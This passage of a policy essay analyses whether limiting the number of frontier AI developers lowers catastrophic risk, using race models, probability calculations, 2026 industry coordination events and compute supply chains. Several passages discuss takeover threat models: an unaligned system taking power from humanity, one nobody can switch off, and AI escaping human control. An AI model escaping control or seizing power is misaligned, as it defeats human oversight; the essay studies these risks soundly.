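Bostrom argues that halving the number of destructive people might lower the risk of catastrophe by only 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose a thousand people would use a new weapon if they could. Suppose also that the number of attacks needed to devastate civilisation is unknown, but is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Cutting the thousand to 500 helps only if the number needed lies between 500 and 1,000. That range makes up log(2)/log(1,000), or about a tenth, of the dangerous cases on this logarithmic scale. With a million willing attackers, halving their number would remove only about a twentieth of the dangerous cases.

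An AI developer is more likely to be reckless than to intend destruction, and Bostrom has a better parallel for recklessness. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1 per cent chance of ignition, which would take ten more years to rule out. The American scientists would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. He classes this as a problem of incentives, since powerful actors would have had reason to run a risk that fell on everybody. He also notes that such calculations can be badly wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a test bomb to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

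Bostrom thinks the only general protection would be policing that could stop any small group in time, together with global governance strong enough to bind states. He considers limits on particular technologies useful but partial. Restricting materials, he says, works only when the dangerous activity needs something uncommon. Advocates of controlling frontier training treat AI chips as such a material. The policing he describes could include everyone wearing cameras and microphones. He deliberately says almost nothing about the dangers of concentrating so much power.

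The hypothesis is the clearest form of premise 2, but it does not establish the premise. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. Even if the urn contains a black ball, frontier AI might not be it. That depends on whether defenders could keep up, which the hypothesis does not settle.

### The case for resilience

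In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society, and reject treating it as a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. One of the main defences they propose is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Examples include paying outsiders to report flaws (bug bounties), helping hospitals and power grids that cannot defend themselves, and improving the monitoring of dangerous materials. Such measures work whether an attack comes from a licensed developer's model, an open one or no AI at all.

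They think restriction is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If one technical breakthrough made frontier models much cheaper to train, the protection would fail everywhere at once, leaving a society that had relied on it with few other defences. They also expect restrictions to escalate, because keeping a dangerous capability from everyone who might misuse it would require a government to control open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They point out that the US government once treated encryption software as a dangerous export and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. The courts and later administrations undid those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

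Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the case for a period of much faster progress. They expect AI capabilities to continue improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They treat alignment as one defence among many, and resilience as the most neglected. They criticise both the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics for believing that a superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle. In their view, the speed of human and organisational change will continue to limit how fast AI transforms society.

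If those limits also applied to an unaligned system, others would have time to notice it and respond. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. An unaligned system could skip it too. Their evidence about what AI can do is stronger. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks with a checkable answer, where AI has advanced rapidly, and long, open-ended ones. In their first trials of AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Taking power from humanity against opposition would be a long, open-ended task, so this weakness offers some reassurance about the systems of 2026. It offers much less reassurance about later systems, and the same team plans to repeat the trials as models improve.

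Resilience also assumes that society survives the first incident and learns from it, which is reasonable for most cyberattacks. But preparation for a disease that kills billions, or for a system that nobody can switch off, would have to be complete beforehand. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have a poor record of investing in such preparation, because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies.

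### How long a delay would have to be

Restriction and resilience can complement each other. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people can see a dangerous capability coming and when it is widely available, which defenders can use to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that adapting society to AI is a crucial complement to changing what AI systems can do.

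Toner opposes trying to prevent the spread of a fixed capability indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing it falls steeply once someone has achieved it. She imagines that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She favours limited delays, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while, and better forecasts of what the next models will be able to do.

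Whether a delay is long enough depends on how much time the defences need. Let W be the warning before the first model has the capability, S the time it then takes to spread to likely attackers, R the extra time that a restriction adds, and D the time needed to build the defences and put them in place. Society is ready in time if

W + S + R ≥ D

In an invented case, defenders get six months' warning and the capability then takes a year to spread, so they have 18 months to prepare. If large software companies can prepare in 15 months, they need no restriction. If hospitals need three years, they will be exposed for 18 months, and a restriction that adds six months cuts this to a year. If new vaccine factories need five years, the same restriction still leaves three years of exposure. Delay also helps little unless somebody uses it to prepare, because D counts from the start of serious work.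 Kapoor and Narayanan believe that restriction can add at most a few months because open-weight models are so close behind the frontier, so they would put the effort into shortening D.

Toner says that adaptation buffers address misuse, not the risk of AI taking over. People have long experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none with machines more capable than themselves. Still, the comparison of times is useful for unaligned systems. If a careful developer reaches some level of capability a year before a careless one, that lead serves as S. Aligned systems then have a year to look for flaws and strengthen defences before an equally capable unaligned system exists.

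If the first system at that level is itself unaligned, S is zero. Rules that slow the spread of a finished model do not help, because the danger begins once the system is running, perhaps before any release. Only a limit on training could add time, and D is then the time needed to solve alignment or find a way to contain a system more capable than any other available. Toner is more favourable to controls aimed at the frontier than to those aimed at a fixed capability. She thinks chip export limits could realistically reduce the number of actors able to build the enormous computing clusters that frontier training requires.

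Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but without enforcement elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

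## How the number of developers changes the risk

How long a pause delays the next frontier system depends on who else could train it. Premise 3 is the broader claim that the danger grows with the number of actors who can train frontier systems, whether or not anyone pauses. A simple probability calculation supports this claim, but it assumes that developers act independently. Real developers copy, watch and race one another, which can make the risk larger or smaller.

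### Independent failures

Suppose that n developers each train one frontier system, and that each has the same probability p of producing a system that causes a catastrophe. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so one developer's failure makes another's no more or less likely. Each developer avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one fails is therefore

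risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer's probability of failure, p, is 5 per cent, the risk of at least one failure is 23 per cent with five developers and 92 per cent with fifty. For fifty developers to be as safe as five, each would have to reduce its probability of failure to about 0.5 per cent. These values of p are invented, since no frontier system has caused a catastrophe from which anyone could estimate p.

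Each extra developer adds less risk than the one before. The sixth adds about four percentage points and the fifty-first adds less than half a point. A limit that cut fifty developers to 25 would therefore achieve little, because the risk would still be 72 per cent. But when n × p is small, the risk is roughly n × p, so halving the number of developers reduces it about as much as halving each developer's chance of failure.

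Developers also differ in how careful they are, so who trains can matter more than how many do. One careless developer with a 25 per cent chance of failure is more dangerous than five careful ones combined, at 5 per cent each. If all six train, the risk is 42 per cent. Excluding the careless one lowers it to 23 per cent, while excluding four of the careful ones lowers it only to 29 per cent. An authority that only limited the number of developers could therefore do worse than one that admitted more of them but chose well.

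The formula counts developers, but the risk comes from each new system. Four developers that each train five frontier systems produce as many systems as twenty developers that each train one. The two cases differ somewhat, because systems from the same developer share staff and methods and are likely to share faults.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), objects to the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that developers' choices change the odds, and that one developer's choices can change another's. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company publishes safety techniques that others adopt, and its responsible practices attract staff, so rivals match those practices to try to win staff back. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and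 reports that those companies then become much more interested in adopting that practice.

If Amodei is right, an extra developer can lower the total risk. Four developers with an 8 per cent chance of failure each give a total risk of 28 per cent. If a fifth joins and its example brings every developer's chance of failure down to 5 per cent, the total falls to 23 per cent. But Amodei's evidence is his own experience as head of a company with an interest in the conclusion. He also grants that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom too, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

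### Correlated failures

Frontier developers use similar methods, train on much of the same text and hire one another's researchers, so if one makes a mistake, others are likely to make it too. The number of developers therefore affects the risk less than it would if their failures were independent. In the extreme case, where a flaw in a shared method makes either every system fail or none, the risk is 5 per cent however many developers there are.

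Partial correlation is more realistic. There might be a 4 per cent chance of a flaw that ruins every system, plus an independent chance of failure for each developer that brings its total to 5 per cent. Failures might also be correlated because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Suppose it is equally likely to be easy, in which case no developer fails, or hard, in which case each has a 10 per cent chance of failing. In both examples each developer's overall chance of failure is 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one fails varies a great deal.

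| Assumption | One developer | Five developers | Fifty developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 5% | 23% | 92% |
| Alignment easy or hard, equally likely | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Mostly a shared flaw | 5% | 9% | 43% |
| Entirely a shared flaw | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The number of developers still matters in every row but the last. If their failures are independent, fifty developers are four times as dangerous as five, but only about two and a half times as dangerous if alignment turns out to be either easy for everyone or hard for everyone.

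Correlated failures make an unaligned system harder to contain, which the table does not show. When failures are independent, an unaligned system probably appears alongside aligned systems of similar strength, which can help to contain it. A flaw shared by all the systems would leave none to help. Five developers using different methods are more likely to produce at least one unaligned system than five using the same method, but less likely to produce only unaligned systems.

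### The unilateralist's curse

Having more developers can increase the risk even if each one is careful and wants the best for everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the "unilateralist's curse", which arises in a group of agents who could each take a step that would affect all the others. Each agent cares only about the common good but has to judge for itself whether the step is wise. If they all act on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best.

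*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the winner's curse in auctions. Whoever wins an auction may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the developer that goes ahead with a dangerous training run is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger.

Suppose that training a certain system would do net harm of 1 unit, and that each developer's estimate of its value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the system to be beneficial. With five developers making independent estimates, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent. The risk rises even though no developer's judgement is worse, because the most optimistic developer decides whether the system is trained.

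Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which an agent in this position should give weight to the fact that others could have acted but have not. In the example, five developers could bring the chance of a mistake back to 16 per cent if each went ahead only when it expected a benefit of at least 0.8 units, rather than whenever it expected any benefit.

A licensing body that needed everyone's agreement could make the opposite mistake and block a beneficial system. If the system would do 1 unit of good and any of five developers could veto it, the most pessimistic would decide, and the project would go ahead only 42 per cent of the time. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay against the principle of conformity, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support the principle. People who acted without general approval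 have produced much progress. The case for conformity is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible, because society can then learn nothing from letting the optimist try.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* applies the curse to AI, warning that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Far fewer actors have the compute for frontier training, so the number of estimates that matter is well below 72. Developers' estimates are also not independent, because they read much of the same research. But commercial interest, which the example leaves out, probably pushes all of them towards optimism. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely,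 but that decision would not bind a more optimistic competitor.

### A race to build the first system

Developers do not react to one another in either the probability formula or the curse. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which they do. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

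A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team that skips all precautions gains only one point on a scale of ten. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team with no precautions beats the strongest team that takes them all.

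Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own. The simplest case is one where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a very small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, as opposed to seeing a rival win, is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The price is that whenever it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, a disaster is more likely by ε. At equilibrium the gain equals the price, which gives

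s = μ/(e × n), or s = 1 if this comes to more than 1

The probability of disaster is 1 − s. It rises with the number of teams, n, because when there are more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the advantage of skimping on safety stays the same. The probability also rises with enmity between teams and falls as skill becomes more important.

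If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the weaker teams take fewer precautions. If all the capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team. It chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, which leaves it just fast enough that the second team gains nothing by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when μ = 2.

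| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk rises with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's progress, which surprised the researchers. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to gamble that a team without this information lacks.

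Even in this model, extra teams reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. This is because only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

The results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that there is one race with one winner, and that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. It assumes that safety work always slows a team down, so a safety method that also made a better product would remove the problem. It also assumes that every team is equally hostile to every other and that a disaster is equally bad for all. The single-winner assumption fits 2026 poorly, because several companies sell frontier models and the leader's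 rivals keep training. If the rivals' systems can cause disasters too, the risk comes both from the separate chances in the first calculation and from the carelessness that racing produces.

### Later models and an experiment

*To regulate or not (2019)* replaces the single choice of safety with a race of many rounds. In each round, a team either follows safety procedures, which takes money and time, or ignores them and moves faster. A team that ignores them risks a setback, and the risk grows the more often it does so. Because the team bears all the harm from its own accidents, it has a selfish reason to be careful however many rivals it has. This assumption suits a product that fails and loses its market, but not a catastrophe that harms everybody.

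*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings (2020)* adds a chance that customers find out about an unsafe team and refuse its products. Suppose a round of the race is worth $100 million in sales, which teams share in proportion to their speed, and that safety costs $10 million and halves a team's speed. Two safe teams earn $40 million each. If one of them drops its precautions, it gets two thirds of the sales, or about $67 million, unless customers find out, in which case it gets nothing. Leaving aside the prize for winning the whole race, the team gains only if the chance of discovery is below 40 per cent. Outside inspection could therefore provide some of the safety that premise 3 sought from limiting the number of developers, at least for faults that an inspector can see.

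People playing such a game behave much as the theorists feared. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)*, participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain this. The players were in an experiment, not running companies, but the result gives a reason to worry that developers just behind the frontier may be more tempted to neglect safety than the leaders are.

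*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) contains the most detailed recent model. It covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its compute to use for making models more capable. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up, but a developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win a large commercial prize.

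Gan asks how much safer a month's delay would have to make the world before a developer would accept it. With N developers the answer is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly rate at which developers discount future profits, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The term N × r appears because each developer counts only one Nth of the danger that its own speed creates. The other term represents the incentive to take the prize from rivals. With three developers and Gan's values (r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075, π = 0.5), a developer accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. A reduction of 0.25 points would be enough under a common rule that maximised the developers' joint profits.

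| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the figures of 18 months and 75 per cent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With 25 per cent instead, which Gan treats as a cautious lower case, a common rule still reduces the risk to about 4 per cent. Gan also assumes that the total hazard at any given speed stays the same however many developers there are, so the rise in risk from two developers to five comes entirely from more intense racing. If each developer instead brings its own fixed hazard, the attraction of the prize peaks at three developers, but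 the total risk still rises with each one added, up to the five that Gan tested.

One of Gan's results contradicts premise 3. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of the research it contributed. Their combined research would then slow to the pace of the common rule, without any limit on who takes part. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger, but the teams in their model learn only how strong their rivals are, while the developers in Gan's model receive everything their rivals discover. Gan accepts that real releases come late, that companies keep some research private and that findings would also reach foreign competitors. Publishing everything would also help outsiders who wanted to build a system without precautions, and Gan's model doesn't include them.

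### Few rivals and close rivals

Every team in a race would usually gain from an agreement to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause (2021)* calculates that, with maximum enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team's expected payoff is the average level of safety divided by the number of teams. If μ is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, two racing teams choose a safety level of 50 per cent and each expect a payoff of 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would expect 0.5. Five racing teams expect 0.04 each, and full precautions would raise this to 0.2. The larger group would gain proportionally more from an agreement but will find it harder to reach one.

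An agreement between developers is harder to sustain when there are more of them. Three developers form three pairs that have to trust each other, ten form 45 and fifty form 1,225. If each developer independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 73 per cent for three developers, 35 per cent for ten and 0.5 per cent for fifty. Each member of a small group also bears a larger share of the danger it creates, and can more easily notice and respond when another breaks the agreement.

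Even a small number of competitors may not be cautious if they fail to agree. When capabilities are public in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up. If two teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.1 and the probability of disaster is 90 per cent. If there are five teams with the same enmity, and the top two have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.2, the leader's safety level is 0.7 and the probability of disaster is 30 per cent. More teams are dangerous on average because they make a close second more likely. With n teams, the average lead is μ/(n + 1), where μ is the maximum possible capability.

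A rule that excluded the three weakest of those five teams would not change the leader's behaviour. It would lower the risk in other ways, by removing three separate chances of failure and making it easier for the two remaining teams to reach an agreement. But if those two are close in capability and hostile, as two governments might be, they would race as intensely as before. Gan's model gives a more favourable picture of two competitors, but it covers only developers that start equally strong, so it cannot show the effect of a gap between them.

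Reducing hostility between developers is another way to lower the risk without reducing their number. A windfall clause, a promise by developers to share any extraordinary profits from AI, would make losing the race less damaging, which in the model means lower enmity (e). With two teams, μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, cutting e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 50 per cent to zero.

### Coordination between developers in 2026

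For much of 2026, the leading developers tried to coordinate a slowdown or explained why they could not slow down alone. Anthropic's main safety document is its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks first released in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, charges that in February 2026 the company dropped the policy's commitments to pause unilaterally (reported in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

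Race models make such a step unsurprising. In Gan's calculation, if one of three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction if the same restraint bound everyone, and the developer that slows down gives up much of its chance at the prize. This does not prove that competition was Anthropic's reason, since a company that had never meant to keep such a promise would have done the same.

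On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, its four layers of control are internal monitoring of models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan estimates that if such audits led every developer to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent, because developers would use some of the added safety to race faster. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety research would cut the risk to 4 per cent.

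The Center for AI Safety organised a public statement against Anthropic on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses it of quietly weakening its safety pledges. Constantin notes that people who seldom agree about AI signed it, including safety researchers, advocates of open-source AI and accelerationists, who want AI as soon as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week and reported that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion from investors.

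The signatories' complaint is close to the unilateralist's curse. Constantin reports that Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said they all saw a danger in a company persuading itself that its dominance would benefit everyone. The curse does not require bad faith, however, so it would apply to Anthropic even if its leaders sincerely believed their own case. The statement is an accusation by critics, and it includes no estimate of whether Anthropic's presence has made its competitors more or less careful, which is the question Amodei's defence depends on.

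Twelve days later Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic acted without any promise of restraint from rivals. This is consistent with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take some precautions and still win, if Anthropic believed that its lead was longer than six weeks. The company also held back only the general release, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a delay gives up sales but need not slow the training of the next model.

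OpenAI proposed something closer to a common rule. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A model with a perplexity of ten is as unsure as if it had to choose between ten equally likely tokens, and stronger models score lower. According to Kaplan's summary of the plan, each developer would promise not to pass a given limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

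On 30 November OpenAI's leaders turned this into two principles in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Downes (2026) quotes. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes thought this a fancy way of setting no limits at all, and a limit does restrain those who set it very little if they can move it whenever they judge themselves ready. The plan would lower p but would not reduce n, the number of developers. Altman and Brockman praise competition in the same piece because it "helps prevent a concentration of power".

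Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, from which perplexity can be calculated directly. But he argued that loss would make a poor limit by itself. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which gives models much of their ability, and a developer could game it. A limit on loss would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

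The exchange shows how two developers can begin to bargain. It also gave each of them better information about how close the other is, which makes racing more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already disclosed more, including how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. But Armstrong and colleagues also noted in 2013 that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Gan adds that a pledge to slow down does not sustain itself, because relative positions stay the same if everyone complies, while a developer that secretly speeds up improves its chances of winning. Some disclosure is therefore unavoidable, and it is safest when combined with limits that bind all parties.

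Antitrust law may also hinder a bargain. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

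The suit is only an allegation, but the suspicion behind it is reasonable, because having so few companies makes it as easy for them to agree on higher prices as on safety precautions. Gan would separate standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, and cites US Department of Justice guidance under which some joint ventures and standard-setting receive a "rule of reason" review, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. If a government set the limit by law, the companies would not have to agree on one among themselves, but someone would still have to check that each company complied.

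## Why computing power can be controlled

A limit is easiest to check when it applies to something physical. Developers make a frontier model out of data, algorithms and compute, with skilled people to combine them. Data, algorithms and the finished model are all information, so anyone who has a copy can easily make another. Compute, however, requires chips, which somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and supply with power. Premise 4 depends on this difference, because it assumes that an authority could control compute even if it could not control the other ingredients.

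### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues attribute the difference to four properties. One is that compute is detectable, meaning that outsiders can find it. The example run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, on 39,000 H100s, draws as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. The data centre can be as large as several football fields, and its owner needs permits, cooling equipment and a very large power connection. Someone could still hide it underground or inside another industrial plant, and a satellite image cannot show whether a building holds AI chips or ordinary servers, or what the machines are computing.

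Compute is excludable, because whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. While one customer is using all of a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. But once a researcher has published an algorithm, any number of people can use it at the same time, and taking the paper down does not remove their copies.

Compute can also be measured, because chips can be counted and their speeds are known. An inspector who finds 10,000 H100s knows they can perform at most about 3 × 10^26 operations a year in the number format common in training, and about 1.3 × 10^26 in practice. Talent can't be calculated in a similar way, because measures such as citation counts are a poor guide to what a research team can build. Comparisons between different chips are rougher. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and notes that a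 chip's real usefulness depends on the task.

Finally, very few companies supply the most advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues rate the ingredients of AI and the finished model on all four properties.

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
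| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Finished model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements. Their ratings for finished models help explain why they want to regulate development as well as use. Few organisations can make a frontier model, but a finished one is hard to find and easy to copy, and nobody can withhold it after its developer publishes the weights. A thief or a hostile state could run a stolen model on a small number of chips that no regulator knew about. An authority has a better chance of controlling a model before training, when the developer still needs tens of thousands of chips.

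### Seeing, allocating and enforcing

Sastry and colleagues argue that control of compute gives a government three powers. It can see who is developing what, for example by requiring cloud companies to report very large jobs or by keeping a register of chips. It can allocate compute, giving more to defensive research or slowing the whole field. It can also enforce rules, by cutting off a developer that breaks them or by making manufacturers limit how fast chips exchange data, so that nobody could link enough of them for a frontier run. The second and third powers depend on the first, because a regulator can cut off only the developers it has found, and allocation achieves little if developers who are given no compute can buy chips unnoticed.

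The companies that run the hardware have these powers before any government does. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which focuses on military AI, describes how each power can work against the state. If a company keeps the only record of what its chips are doing, the government cannot check that record. A company that carries out the government's orders can refuse one it disputes. The government will also find it hard to punish a company that it relies on for its own computing.

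### The supply chain

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, and the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that can do this. They cost about $250 million each, according to Daily Sabah. ASML says the machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). ASML can therefore refuse to sell a chipmaker a new machine, and could probably stop an existing one by withdrawing its engineers.

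Chinese chipmakers have had no access to EUV machines since 2019, when the Netherlands blocked the sales under American pressure. China now has its own prototype and officially aims to produce working chips on it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. ASML's chief executive calls Chinese progress "not very strong", though his company has an interest in that opinion. Sirois (2026), in *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly*, also reports that ASML's planned output for 2027 and 2028 falls short of demand, so even approved customers cannot quickly get more machines.

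Lithography is a chokepoint because it has so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the later stages of chip production. But several governments have a say in how to use that chokepoint. In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister told parliament that his government opposed a US bill that would force allies to tighten their controls on China. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the bill would extend to the sale and servicing of ASML's less advanced machines. Those machines matter because some analysts, according to Sastry and colleagues, think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, though much less efficiently.

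Foundries buy lithography machines to make chips that other companies design. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that Taiwan's TSMC earned 72.5 per cent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for China's SMIC. These figures cover chips of every kind, so they probably understate TSMC's share of the most advanced ones. TSMC could refuse any chip designer, which would then struggle to find another manufacturer with the same technology. Designers already have to compete for space on TSMC's most advanced production lines, because AI processors have filled them.

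An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough that the processor doesn't sit idle. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK Hynix had 50 per cent of this market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent. The first two are South Korean and Micron is American, so a chip designer would probably lose access only if both governments agreed. SK Hynix's share has fallen from 64 per cent in a year, but the gain went to Samsung rather than a newcomer. The Chinese company CXMT has reached 10 per cent of the wider memory market, but Counterpoint lists no fourth supplier of high-bandwidth memory.

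Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It could refuse to sell to a start-up, a cloud company or a whole country, but the largest buyers can design their own chips. Google has computing power equivalent to about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, and its own chips provide nearly 4 million of that, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Amazon also designs AI chips.

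Most finished chips go to a few very large companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All except Meta rent chips to others over the internet, and they could refuse to rent to a developer that has none of its own.

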